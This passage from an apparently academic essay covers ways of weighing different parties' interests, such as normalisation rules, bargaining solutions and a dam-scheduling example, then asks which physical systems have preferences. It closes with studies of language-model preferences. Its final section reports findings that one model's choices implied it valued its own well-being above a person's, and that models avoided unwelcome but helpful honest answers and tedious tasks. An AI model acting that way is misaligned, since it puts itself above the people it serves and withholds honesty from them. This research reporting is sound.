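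All three rules select B. Karni and Weymark's defence of the range-normalised sum begins by using gambles to measure everyone's strength of preference. If the farmer's scores are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, he is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C. Moving from C to B is therefore worth as much to him as a 60-percentage-point rise in his chance of getting his best outcome. Karni and Weymark then require the observer to be indifferent between two options whenever two people disagree about them with equal strength and nobody else cares. Together with Harsanyi's assumptions, this requirement makes the weights equal.

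Karni and Weymark say that comparing different people's strengths on this measure is a normative judgement. The comparison treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. Many economists have rejected that judgement. *Fair Utilitarianism* says that scores from 0 to 1 have appeared in the literature many times and have been criticised almost as often.

### The "equal say" argument for variance

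The main argument for dividing by the standard deviation comes from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. The paper is mostly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to give an equal say to each theory she finds equally likely, but the authors expect the arguments to apply to comparisons between people too.

A party that scores every schedule the same has no influence on the choice, so one can measure a party's influence by the distance between its scores and the nearest set of equal scores. For the farmer, that set is 53.3 for every schedule. His scores differ from it by 46.7, 6.7 and 53.3, and the square root of the sum of their squares gives a distance of 71.2. The fishers' distance is 7.1, so the farmer has about ten times as much influence on the raw sum. Dividing each party's scores by their standard deviation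 gives the parties equal influence, because the distance is proportional to the standard deviation.

But other ways of measuring distance lead to different rules. If distance depends only on the largest gap, the same argument leads to range normalisation. If it depends on the sum of the gaps without squaring, the argument leads to a rule based on distances from the median. The paper therefore adds a second argument, about voting power. Suppose we give one party slightly more weight and measure how much the decision improves, on average, by that party's own scores. Only variance normalisation makes this improvement the same for every party.

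Their best case against range normalisation concerns a woman called Sophie. She is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1 per cent confidence in a view on which every action is either permissible or absolutely wrong, and lying is absolutely wrong. Range normalisation treats one lie on the second view as equal in badness to ten billion lives of agony on the first. Sophie would then have to tell the truth to a murderer at her door who is looking for her family. The rule gives too much influence to any view that sorts nearly everything into two classes.

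Needs can also produce all-or-nothing scores. If water is either safe or unsafe for the infants, their scores are all 0 or 1, and over many decisions range normalisation will give them more influence than a party whose scores are mostly near the middle. Some people will welcome that result for infants, but it comes from how their scores are distributed, so a man who cares only whether his lawn is perfectly green would benefit in the same way.

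### Adding the infants

In a wet year, the river always has enough water for the town, but fast water carries mud that can clog the filters. Suppose A meets 100 per cent of the infants' need for safe water, B 99 per cent and C 98 per cent.

Range normalisation stretches these figures to 1, 0.5 and 0. The sums become 2.0 for A, 1.6 for B and 1.0 for C, so the system switches from B to A. If the engineer leaves the infants' figures as shares of the need, the sums are 2.00, 2.09 and 1.98, and the system still chooses B.

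The stretched scores would be the same if the schedules met 100, 50 and 0 per cent of the need. They show where each schedule falls between the infants' worst and best, but not how much is at stake between the two. Variance normalisation has the same fault when it uses only these three schedules, and it also changes the choice to A. The rule that raises the lowest score still selects B, because A is the worst schedule for the fishers. But it would also select B if B met only half of the infants' need and A met all of it, since the lowest score would still be 0.5 for B and 0 for A.

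Leaving the need as a share also assumes that losing all their safe water would matter as much for the infants as going from his best schedule to his worst would for the farmer. If the engineer multiplies the infants' share by a weight w, A scores 1 + w and B scores 1.1 + 0.99w, so A wins when w is above 10. Someone who considers that 99 per cent means one infant in a hundred drinking unsafe water may well want a weight that high. She would then choose A, which also wins on the stretched scores, but for a reason that isn't reflected in those scores. Giving the two interests equal consideration requires judging how much each loss matters, and that judgement sets w.

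### How the list of options changes the result

The mistake with the infants happens because the scale depends on the schedules under discussion. *Statistical normalization methods* calls this a narrow method and recommends a broad one, which sets each party's scale from all the decisions that might come up. Some of those decisions could leave the infants with no safe water, so a difference of two percentage points would stay small on that scale.

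However, a broad method needs a list of possible decisions and their probabilities. The paper suggests using the probabilities that the decision-maker had before learning anything about the world. It concedes that this is much harder to apply, and defends it as an account of what makes a decision right, which need not be something anyone can follow, but an engineer needs a rule that the system can compute.

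Narrow methods are easy to compute, but they can give strange results. With just the farmer and the fishers, B beats A by 1.1 to 1.0. Without C on the list, each party has one favourite and one least favourite, so A and B tie. A fourth option, D, opens all the gates at once. The farmer scores it −900 and the fishers score it 0. When D joins A, B and C on the list, the farmer's normalised scores for those three become 1.00, 0.96 and 0.90, because D is so much worse for him. The sums are 1.00, 1.46 and 1.90, so whoever added D, which nobody wanted, has made the system choose C, which ruins the farmer's harvest.

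Arrow's independence condition forbids this kind of dependence on a third option. Dhillon and Mertens argue that any meaningful comparison between people must violate it, because claims about how strongly someone prefers one option to another depend on comparisons with other options. Their argument explains why D can matter but doesn't justify how much it matters here.

Narrow methods can also produce cycles of choices. When only two schedules are available, each party gives 1 to the one it likes better and 0 to the other, however strongly it feels, so adding the scores amounts to a majority vote. Suppose one party ranks the schedules A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B by two votes to one, B beats C and C beats A. If the options came up in pairs, the operator could keep changing the gates for ever. Every narrow method based on statistics such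 as the range or variance provably leads to cycles of this kind.

### Giving everyone the same fraction

Bargaining theory offers rules that compare how satisfied the parties are. John Nash's solution multiplies their gains and chooses the option with the highest product. If gains are measured from each party's worst schedule, the products are 100 × 0 for A, 60 × 5 for B and 0 × 10 for C, so B wins. The units don't affect the result, because multiplying the farmer's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten.

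Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution for two parties. Their rule gives both parties the same fraction of the most that each could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Under this rule, if the operator can change schedules from year to year, it would use B for ten years out of eleven and C for the other. The farmer's average score is then 10/11 × 0.6 and the fishers' is (10 × 0.5 + 1)/11, both about 0.55.

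A related rule, relative leximin, works for any number of parties. It chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. If options tie, it compares their second-lowest scores, and so on. If one schedule gives two parties scores of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.9, leximin chooses the second. Strict equality would choose the first, even though it leaves one party worse off and neither better off.

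Bargaining solutions depend on what would happen if the parties failed to agree. Johannes Treutlein (2023) sees this as a strength. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, he studies how agents with different values might cooperate without any contact, and argues against variance normalisation because it can leave a party worse off than if nobody had compromised. If the river would otherwise flood every spring as it used to, the fishers already have C. They would lose half of what they have if a normalised sum selected B, and might reasonably refuse. But starting from the status quo favours those whom it already suits, and it gives parties a reason to threaten each other, which infants cannot do because they have nothing to withhold.

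Equal satisfaction works especially badly when someone is very hard to satisfy. Suppose a resident wants complete silence by the river, and no schedule can give him more than 3 per cent of his ideal. Schedule B gives him 2 per cent, the farmer 60 per cent and the fishers 50 per cent. A rule that raises the lowest score would instead choose a schedule that gives him 3 per cent and cuts the others to 10 per cent each. Measuring his satisfaction against the best available schedule, rather than his ideal, avoids this problem, but that is range normalisation again, and it would treat the one-point difference as if it were the full range of his satisfaction.

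### Proportional satisfaction of needs

Proportional satisfaction seems better suited to needs, because "enough" gives a need a natural upper limit. If one house needs 60 litres of water, another needs 30 and only 45 are available, giving each house 22.5 litres would meet three eighths of the larger need and three quarters of the smaller one. Proportional satisfaction gives them 30 and 15 litres, which meets half of each need. The shortfalls are still unequal, at 30 litres for the first house and 15 for the second.

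Meeting the same fraction of different needs can affect people very unequally. A town that met 80 per cent of every need would leave each child without a fifth of her schooling and each infant without a fifth of his safe water. A rule of equal satisfaction would also forbid the town to move money from schools to water, since the two needs would no longer be met equally.

Equal satisfaction fails in a different way when a need has a threshold. In the earlier example, a town and a village each need 60 units of water from a river that supplies only 100. Suppose that their treatment plants cannot run on less than 60. Dividing the water equally gives each plant 83 per cent of what it needs, so neither can run. Giving 60 units to one plant would at least provide safe water for some people. The operator could toss a coin to choose the plant, but that would give the two places equal chances instead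 of equal satisfaction.

### Chapman's lottery between unlike values

A fair coin toss is harder to justify when the groups differ in size. Chapman's *Counting the Numbers Fairly* discusses a choice between saving one person and saving five others. The philosopher John Taurek would toss a coin, because nobody in the larger group stands to lose more than the one person does. Many people think the five should count for more. Chapman treats saving lives and giving everyone a fair chance as incommensurable values, meaning no common unit measures both, and looks for the lottery that satisfies each value in the same proportion.

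He compares this to draining two barrels. If each loses a third of its water, we know both have lost the same proportion without knowing which barrel is bigger. Proportions therefore allow a comparison without a common unit.

Let p be the chance that the lottery saves the one person. The expected number of survivors is p + 5(1 − p), out of a possible five. Fairness is greatest when p = 0.5, so the lottery achieves p/0.5 of the maximum. Setting the two proportions equal gives

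(5 − 4p)/5 = p/0.5

and therefore p = 5/14, or about 0.357. Each value is then 71 per cent satisfied. A more familiar lottery, which gives each group a chance in proportion to its size, would save the one person only a sixth of the time.

For a larger group of n people, Chapman's equation gives p = n/(3n − 1), which is 0.345 for ten people and approaches one third as n grows. Under this lottery, there would be about a one-in-three chance of letting a million people die to save one. Chapman notices that extra lives soon stop making much difference and thinks Taurek might approve, but most people who wanted the numbers to count will not.

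The result also depends on where the scale starts. Chapman measures the good of saving lives from zero survivors, although every available lottery saves at least one person. If we start from one survivor instead, the proportion achieved is (4 − 4p)/4, or 1 − p. Setting this equal to p/0.5 gives p = 1/3, whatever the size of the larger group. So the method needs a worst point and a best point for each value, even though it doesn't need a common unit, and reasonable people can choose different points.

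### Interests without a usable scale

Some interests have no point of complete satisfaction. Suppose a conservationist would always like more otters, and the three schedules would leave 40, 50 and 60 of them. If the engineer treats 100 otters as complete satisfaction, the conservationist's scores for the best and worst schedules differ by 0.2. If the engineer uses 10,000 instead, the scores differ by 0.002, and the conservationist has almost no influence. Karni and Weymark assume a finite list of outcomes, which guarantees a best and a worst option, but the engineer then has to decide which outcomes belong on the list.

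When values are incomparable, preferences can fix the ends of the scale but not the scores between them. Suppose the fishers prefer C to A but cannot rank B against either, much as the fisher's daughter could not rank nursing against the family boat. Their normalised score for B could be any number x from 0 to 1. With the farmer's 0.6 added, B beats the other schedules if x is above 0.4 and loses if it is below. The fishers' preferences do not determine x, so whoever chooses it decides whether B wins. *Statistical normalization methods* tentatively suggests using its approach for incommensurable goods, such as people's well-being and the state of the environment, to give each equal consideration. Giving each value equal influence in this way is quite different from Singer's equal consideration of like interests.

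Equalizing satisfaction raises a further problem when people have an interest in doing something themselves. A system can satisfy the farmer by sending him water, but the fishers' satisfaction depends partly on what they do. Suppose they decide to spend half the season repairing their boats, and their measured satisfaction falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A system designed to raise the lowest score would then try to compensate them, perhaps by taking more water from the farmer, or by delivering fish if the measure counts those. But the fishers have no complaint, because the river was there for them to use. For interests like theirs, the system should secure a fair opportunity to do the activity and let people decide how much of it to do.

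### Aggregating policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) avoid numerical scales by using only people's rankings. They look for one policy to serve several people who have different rewards in the same environment. They reject adding up the rewards because doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total without changing anything she does. A value learner that watches her behaviour therefore cannot tell the doubled rewards from the originals.

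When there are only a few options, we can count how many a person ranks below a given one. There are infinitely many policies, however, because a policy can leave some choices to chance. Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. Described this way, the policies form a solid shape, and a policy's rank for a given person is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies she likes less.

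At the dam, suppose the operator can divide the year between the three schedules in any proportions, and each party's satisfaction with a mix is the average of their scores, weighted by time. The possible mixes form a triangle. The farmer prefers B alone to 60 per cent of its area, and the fishers prefer B alone to 50 per cent. Borda's voting rule adds up these shares as ranks, giving B a total of 1.1 and A and C 1.0 each. Adding the infants' ranks gives A 2.0 and B 1.6, as range normalisation did. Rankings avoid arbitrary units but leave out how much is at stake. For the infants, B ranks above half of the mixes whether schedules A, B and C meet 100, 99 and 98 per cent of their need or 100, 50 and 0.

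Another rule, the proportional veto core, protects minorities by letting any group block a share of the policies equal to its share of the population. One party out of three can block the third of the mixes it likes least, and two together can block two thirds. The fishers will block A. The farmer and the infants' representative will together block using B all year, because they both prefer the same 40 per cent of mixes to it, which is more than the third they need. The surviving mixes use B for most of the year and A for between 9 and 18 per cent of it. This is a decent compromise if the infants' water is seriously at risk, but if only two percentage points separate the schedules, it takes water from the fishers for little benefit.

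Alamdari and colleagues also leave out anyone who is indifferent between all policies, since equal scores can't be rescaled to range from 0 to 1. That is harmless for people who really don't care. But to a system that learns preferences from choices, an infant who has made none looks equally indifferent, so the rule would leave her out too.

### Weighting by the probability of having interests

The farmer, the fishers and the infants certainly have something at stake, but the mussels in the riverbed may not. Proposals to include all sentient beings, such as Moret's, must handle many such cases, and one natural response is to multiply a claimant's score by the probability that it has any interests.

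Suppose the mussels would do worst under A and best under C, with B halfway between, so their normalised scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying these scores by q, the probability that the mussels have interests, and adding them to the totals in which the infants' need was left as a share gives 2.00 for A, 2.09 + 0.5q for B and 1.98 + q for C. C has the highest total when q is above 0.22, so even a fairly small chance that the mussels have interests is enough to change the schedule, because the other parties' claims are so evenly balanced.

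The order of the steps matters. If the engineer multiplies the mussels' scores by q first, range normalisation then stretches them from a range of 0 to q back to a range of 0 to 1. This cancels out the probability, so mussels with a one-in-a-thousand chance of having interests count as much as an infant who certainly has them.

Even when the probabilities are in the right order, they don't measure how strong the interests would be. A mussel that can feel may feel very little. If we also account for possible strength, a tiny probability of an enormous interest can outweigh everything else. *Statistical normalization methods* describes the equivalent problem for moral theories. Someone might give a one-in-a-million chance to the view that a lie is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If she multiplies probabilities by stakes, that view will settle nearly every choice that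 involves a lie, even when lying would save billions of people. Normalisation prevents this by limiting how much any view can count. But the same limit would be unfair to a being that really did have far more at stake than the others.

Counting each mussel separately changes the result again. If a thousand mussels each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of having interests, their combined weight is 1, well above the 0.22 needed to choose C. The engineer would have to decide what counts as one claimant, which is even harder for an entire wetland. She would also need a basis for the probability, which depends on what it takes for a physical system to want anything.

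## When a physical system can be said to have preferences

An objective meant to serve all preferences needs a test for which things have preferences. A farmer would pass any sensible test and a bag of cement would presumably fail, but mussels, thermostats and language models are harder to place. Economists rarely face this problem because their models start with a list of agents and a utility function for each. Anyone applying such an objective to the physical world must first decide which arrangements of matter are agents and what they want.

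*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a rule for deriving preferences from physics that applies to any arrangement of matter. It is the most explicit attempt to do this, but the rule has difficulties.

### Inferring a goal from a pattern of cells

Oesterheld models the world as a cellular automaton, which is a set of cells, each in one of a few states, and a rule that determines the cells' next states from their current ones. A "structure" is the pattern on any finite group of cells at a given time step. In a world like ours, a fisher, her boat, and the left half of her boat would each be a structure. A history, h, is the complete sequence of states from the beginning onwards.

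To decide whether a structure "wants" to maximise some utility function u over histories, Oesterheld imagines meeting a very odd organism. One could put it in various surroundings and see what it tends to increase. But some quantities increase anyway. Entropy grows almost everywhere, so nobody would call it the organism's goal. Other goals are too contrived to be believable. Bayes' theorem allows for both points:

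P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s)

Here s is the structure at its time step. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put s there, and P(u) is how plausible the goal u is before anyone looks at s. Dividing by P(s) makes the probabilities of all goals add up to one. The chooser is imaginary, and Oesterheld accepts that no "true intention" lies behind a structure.

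Suppose a structure fills ten cells, each lit or dark, so there are 1,024 possible patterns. Suppose also that only three goals are possible and that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its prior probability.

| Possible goal | Prior | Chance of choosing this pattern | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (indifferent to everything) | 1/4 | 1/1,024 | 1/4,096 | 5.6% |
| Keep the neighbouring cells half lit | 1/64 | 1/4 | 1/256 | 88.9% |
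| Have exactly this pattern here | 1/4,096 | 1 | 1/4,096 | 5.6% |

An indifferent chooser would pick a pattern at random, but one with the goal of keeping the neighbours half lit would pick this pattern a quarter of the time, because four patterns serve that goal equally well. The structure probably has this goal, because few patterns serve it and the goal has a short description.

The structure's welfare is then the average of the utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

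U = Σ P(u | s) · u(h)

If a goal scores 1 when achieved and 0 otherwise, and indifference always scores 0, the structure's welfare is about 0.94 when its neighbours stay half lit and 0.06 when they don't. Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step, and the history with the highest total is best. He doesn't need a list of agents because he expects meaningless structures to get high probabilities only for indifference, which doesn't affect decisions.

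### Stones, crystals and thermostats

Any system's behaviour fits some utility function, even that of a thermostat or a stone rolling down a hill. niplav (2023), a pseudonymous blogger, points out that if behaviour is the only test for preferences, every physical system has them, and a system in equilibrium seems to have satisfied them.

Oesterheld's formula deals well with the idea that a stone wants to fall. If all 1,024 patterns fall equally well, a chooser who wants something to fall has no reason to pick the stone's pattern over any other. With a prior of 1/64, the goal of falling ends up a sixteenth as probable as indifference.

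Made-to-measure goals, such as wanting to have exactly this pattern, are harder to exclude. Only one pattern serves such a goal, so the chooser is certain to pick it, and only a low prior can count against the goal. In the table, the prior is just low enough to produce a tie with indifference. This happens because a ten-cell pattern without any regularity takes about ten bits to describe, which lowers the goal's prior by a factor of 1,024, and an indifferent chooser is less likely to pick the pattern by the same factor. Which goal comes out ahead then depends on how many further bits each needs, and so on the choice of programming language, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's result about human choices.

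The problem is worse for regular patterns. "All ten cells dark" might take only six bits to specify, which would make that goal 64 times as probable as indifference. A crystal would then count as having a strong preference to be a crystal. It satisfies this preference just by existing, so a system maximising total preference satisfaction could score highly by filling the world with crystals. Requiring goals to concern something outside the structure would prevent this, but it would also exclude a person's wish to keep her own leg.

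Oesterheld recognises the danger that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the comparison between histories. This danger is hard to check because nobody can compute the formula, which sums over all possible utility functions and would require information about every particle to apply to the real world. The total may also be infinite or depend on the order in which the terms are added. Nor does he fully specify either probability on the right-hand side. P(s | u) needs an account of rational choice, which philosophers still dispute, and P(u) is ultimately subjective. He presents the formula as a first step that later work might revise or discard.

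In *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, Oesterheld treats happiness as believing that one's preferences are satisfied. To measure it, he changes one term in the formula, replacing u(h), the utility of the actual history, with the utility one would expect knowing only the agent's physical state. His example is Anna, who wants to preserve the environment and has read a lot of bad news about it. Her memories imply that things are going badly, so the formula counts her as unhappy even if the news was wrong.

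But people don't believe everything their brains would allow an ideal observer to infer. Bob knows accident statistics that imply a 0.01 per cent chance of dying in a car crash this year, but he thinks he drives better than most people and puts the risk at 0.0001 per cent, so he is happier than the formula implies. The variant also has the same problem with crystals, since a crystal's state is perfect evidence that it is a crystal.

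### Where in the world a preference is

niplav separates the problem of identifying which physical structures have preferences from the problem of locating those preferences within them. Oesterheld's sum avoids drawing boundaries by including every finite group of cells. Ten cells contain 1,023 such groups, not counting the empty one. In a world like ours, the fisher, the fisher without her left boot and the fisher together with her boat would all enter the total separately, and again at every moment. If each of them seems to want a good catch, her preference counts an enormous number of times, and nothing guarantees that a mussel's preferences are multiplied to the same extent.

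In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik compares a brain to an electorate, in which some groups of neurons push for sleep and others for staying up to answer a comment. If staying up wins by 55 per cent to 45, one could count a single weak preference for staying up, or two opposing preferences, with the one for staying up slightly larger. The two methods usually give the same result, because the opposing votes cancel. They can give different results when a person's overall decision doesn't match what most of her neurons were pushing for.

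Tomasik also considers systems larger than a person, such as companies. A company pursues profit strategically, and its goals may not match the conscious desires of anyone who works there. Counting the company's interests as well as its staff's seems to count some people's interests twice. He doesn't feel inclined to care about companies separately, but isn't sure he would still feel that way after further reflection.

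Tomasik gives the thermostat very little weight. Ten million frustrated thermostats would probably matter less to him than one mouse shivering for half a minute. He suggests that complexity adds weight, so a digital thermostat, with its display and small computer, would count for more than a chemical bond. This avoids a sharp line between things with preferences and things without, but we can't determine by measurement how quickly weight should grow with complexity. Because there are far more chemical bonds than mice, that rate could determine which group matters more in total. Tomasik acknowledges that how far to extend the idea of a preference is up to us.

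Looking only at people doesn't solve niplav's location problem either, because if we interpret their behaviour as free of mistakes, nobody ever has an unmet preference.

### Agent or device

Researchers have avoided some of these difficulties by measuring only how well the idea of a goal explains what a system does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description. A device description directly specifies how a system responds to each input. An agent description specifies a goal from which the system's behaviour follows.

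Describing a stone as wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics predicts it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heating when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The Go-playing network in AlphaGo is much easier to describe as having a preference, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and useful.

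To turn this into a probability, Orseau and colleagues start by treating the two kinds of description as equally likely, then use Bayes' theorem to update on how probable each makes the observed behaviour. They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device chose each move based on its last move and what was in front of it, while an agent headed for one of the balloons, with some mistakes.

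When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable as the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was overwhelmingly more probable. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent.

Whether a system is better described as an agent or a device can depend on which descriptions the observer allows. In one case, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned around and went to another. If agents had to keep a single goal, the device description explained this path far better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals along the way, the agent description did, although the path was the same.

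The prior also needs adjusting by hand. With a prior that penalises long computations, almost anything can look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't apply to the planning in an agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals. This is sensible, but it affects which systems count as agents.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the Boltzmann rule to put a number on the same idea. They take a utility function, find the value of β at which the rule best predicts the system's behaviour, and measure how much better this prediction is than a random guess:

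score = max over β of E[log P_β(action) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions and E is the average over what the system actually does. When it isn't clear what the system might be pursuing, the method is to choose a target variable, such as the temperature, and take the highest score that any utility function of that variable achieves.

Suppose a room is cold on half of evenings and warm on the rest, and its heater is either on or off. On a cold evening, the room reaches the right temperature if the heater is on and stays cold if it is off. On a warm evening, the room becomes hot if the heater is on and stays at the right temperature if it is off. The scores depend on whether the target records only whether the temperature is right or also distinguishes cold from hot.

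| Heater | Target: right or wrong | Target: cold, right or hot |
|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Thermostat that is correct 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Heater stuck on | 0 | 0.69 |
| Thermostat wired backwards | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A random guess between two actions has an average log probability of −0.69, and a perfect prediction has an average of 0, so the highest possible score is the difference, 0.69. For the thermostat that is correct 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives the correct action a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is −0.50, so the thermostat scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues also get 0.19 for a mouse that finds its cheese 80 per cent of the time, and 0.69 for one that always finds it.

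The stuck heater gets the temperature right half the time, no better than chance, so it scores 0 on the first target. On the second, it behaves exactly as if it wanted the room as hot as possible. The backwards thermostat gets the maximum score because the measure allows negative values of β. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such systems a negative score instead.

They avoid the triviality problem by letting the researcher leave the system's own actions out of the target. If the target includes them and the utility functions are flexible enough, every deterministic system gets the maximum score. They therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. But the researcher still has to choose a target, and the measure will miss any goal she didn't think of.

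### Why good predictions do not give a goal moral weight

These measures follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. This is a reasonable rule for choosing explanations, but it doesn't show that the goals deserve weight in an objective. Assuming that a Go-playing network wants to win is just as useful for predicting its moves to someone who thinks that losing does it no harm.

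How useful an explanation is also depends on the observer. One of Orseau and colleagues' triangles seems to want to avoid walls, until an observer notices that it just turns whenever a wall is in front of it. The best description of the triangle is then different, even though the triangle is the same. If its goal had deserved weight because assuming that goal helped observers predict its behavior, this discovery would have taken that weight away. By the same reasoning, a neuroscientist who learned to predict the fisher's behavior from her neurons would weaken the fisher's claim to the river.

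The scores don't measure how much is at stake either. MacDermott and colleagues made a task in a small grid world easier by enlarging the goal area. The score for optimal behaviour towards that goal fell, because success was weaker evidence of trying. A person doesn't matter less because her wants are easy to satisfy. A newborn who can't yet reliably get anything she needs might score below the thermostat.

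niplav gives a further example, which is evolution. It is arguably agent-like enough to count as an agent, with copies of DNA as its goal, but few people would feel obliged to spend resources on storing large amounts of DNA.

A defender of preferences can reply that a system must meet other conditions besides being predictable as an agent, such as being conscious. Tomasik suggests that people usually have conscious agents in mind when they talk about preferences. Requiring consciousness would exclude thermostats and probably evolution. But that requirement, like Moret's appeal to sentience, doesn't come from anybody's preferences.

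### What forced choices show about language models

Language models make the problem practical, because they can answer questions about what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

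They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these numbers to the choices:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The formula could fit poorly, since it uses only 1,000 numbers to predict the choices in all 124,750 pairs of the 500 outcomes.

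The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples had cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A), whereas coin tosses would produce cycles in 25 per cent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

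Some of the trade-offs were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers calculated these rates, which appeared in no model's output, from curves in which utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives. If multiplying the number of lives by ten raises utility only a little on such a curve, an equally small difference in utility between lives in two countries implies an exchange rate of ten to one.

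Pooling the two orders also affects what counts as a preference. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time, so the method records it as indifferent, though it might be more accurate to say it has no view about the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues see this as a way to account for framing effects, which people also show.

### Whether the preferences are stable

Later work has repeated the main result on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, in four areas: religions, animals, countries and policies. The 28 fits predicted choices that were not used in the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent and a minimum of 88.9 per cent.

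Other researchers doubt that such results describe the model itself. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes a split between work that treats language models as coherent entities with stable values and work that tests how well those values survive changes in set-up. It argues that deployment context reshapes a model's preferences. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' preferences among films, cites evidence that models answer less consistently when the options are reordered or a statement is negated. The study still uses forced choices because models trained to sound neutral avoid open questions about what they value.

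The disagreement is clearest for choices between money now and money later. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers closely fit a hyperbolic curve, the shape often found in people, and that the fit improved with model size. But they left models without a consistent curve out of the main analysis. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave Qwen3 models a standard questionnaire on such choices, then looked more closely for the points where their answers changed. It reports that the models lack the stable, coherent preference functions found in people. Both findings can be true, since only some models may have a consistent curve.

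Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models to estimate a person's preferences, for example how much she would pay for a flight, a flat or a hotel room. No single utility function reproduced the answers well. This is a problem for a value learner that relies on a model's estimates of what its user wants, but it doesn't show that the models lack preferences of their own, which is a separate question.

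### From answers to actions

Even perfectly consistent answers would not show that a model wants anything. A program that always picks the heavier of two chemical elements has complete and transitive "preferences", and a utility function would predict its choices without error. It would be better evidence of a preference if the model gave something up to act on it.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between models' fitted utilities and their behaviour. The models ranked outcomes consistently, but those rankings did not work as incentives in behavioural experiments.

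Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, got a more positive result by making models do the tasks they chose. In three experiments with 20 models, they found an aversion to tedium: models picked shorter tasks when the work was dull, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be helpful but unwelcome. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models, and Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't explain many of them.

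The two papers tested different things, which may explain why they disagree. A model might rank countries or religions consistently without this affecting its work, and still have robust tendencies about the work itself. Those tendencies need not be wants. Wang and colleagues say that models seek "leisure", by which they mean tasks whose ideal answers resemble what the models write when left to write freely. This could mean that the model likes such tasks (an agent description), or that training has made certain kinds of text more probable, which also affects which task the model picks (a device description). To decide between these descriptions, researchers would need cases where they lead to different predictions.

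Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what three Claude models said with what they did. They asked each model what it would most like to talk about, then put it in a virtual building with four rooms. One room held letters about its favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and insults. In some sessions the model could explore freely. In others, the room with its favourite topics cost 20 coins to enter and the room with insults cost 2, or the first paid 2 coins and the second paid 20.

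Over 90 sessions, Tagliabue and Dung found reliable correlations between stated preferences and behaviour, though they were stronger in some models and conditions than in others. In a second experiment, they gave the three Claude models and a Llama-based model a 42-item well-being questionnaire adapted from one for people. Small changes to the instructions, such as asking for a flower emoji after every word, generally changed the answers, even though the questions meant the same thing.

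The agreement in the first experiment is weaker evidence than it would be if what a model says and what it does were independent. Both come from the same training, and a model trained to play a consistent character would probably choose the topics it says it likes. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that their method assumes the choices reflect preferences rather than a tendency to please people or safeguards added by developers. They also say their results are not strong evidence that the models have preferences in more demanding senses of the word.

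Self-reports are especially weak evidence, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves. Tagliabue and Dung used models that would answer the questionnaire, because most of the commercial models they tried refused up to 80 to 100 per cent of the time. As they point out, a model's denial that it has feelings is no evidence either way if training rewarded it, and the same would be true of a complaint.

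If a model's preferences do depend on context, it is also unclear what would have them. They could belong to the trained network, to the character it plays for a particular company, or to each conversation. The same network may be running ten thousand conversations at once. An objective that counts conversations would then give it ten thousand times as much weight as one that counts networks, on the same evidence about what it chooses.

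## Whether systems without agency can have claims of their own

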